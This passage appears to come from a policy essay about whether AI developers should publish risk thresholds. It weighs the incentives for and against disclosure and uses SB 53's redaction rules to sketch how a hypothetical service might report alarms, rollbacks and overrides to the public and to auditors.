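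Gomez and colleagues argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see early signs of danger, and have the least incentive to report them. Publishing the threshold helps because it gives outsiders a commitment to check and makes it harder for developers to relax the limit quietly.

Companies also have reasons to hesitate. A record stating that 1,500 additional emotionally reliant users are tolerable would look terrible in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and fear of that could lead a company to measure less. act legal notes that, according to the European Commission, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance does not cover everything a company publishes. A company that releases figures may attract criticism that its more secretive competitors avoid. Companies that expect the public to judge them by their thresholds may also choose loose ones they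 are sure to meet.

Requiring every company to publish the same items would remove the disadvantage of publishing first. It would also make loose thresholds visible, though it would not prevent them. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, although a company that tolerated the same harm without a record might have even more trouble defending its decision.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they have to explain the redactions where the law allows and keep the full text for five years. Under a similar rule, the invented service would publish its refusal record each year with the number of alarms, rollbacks and overrides. It would give the test prompts and the reasons for each override to an auditor instead.
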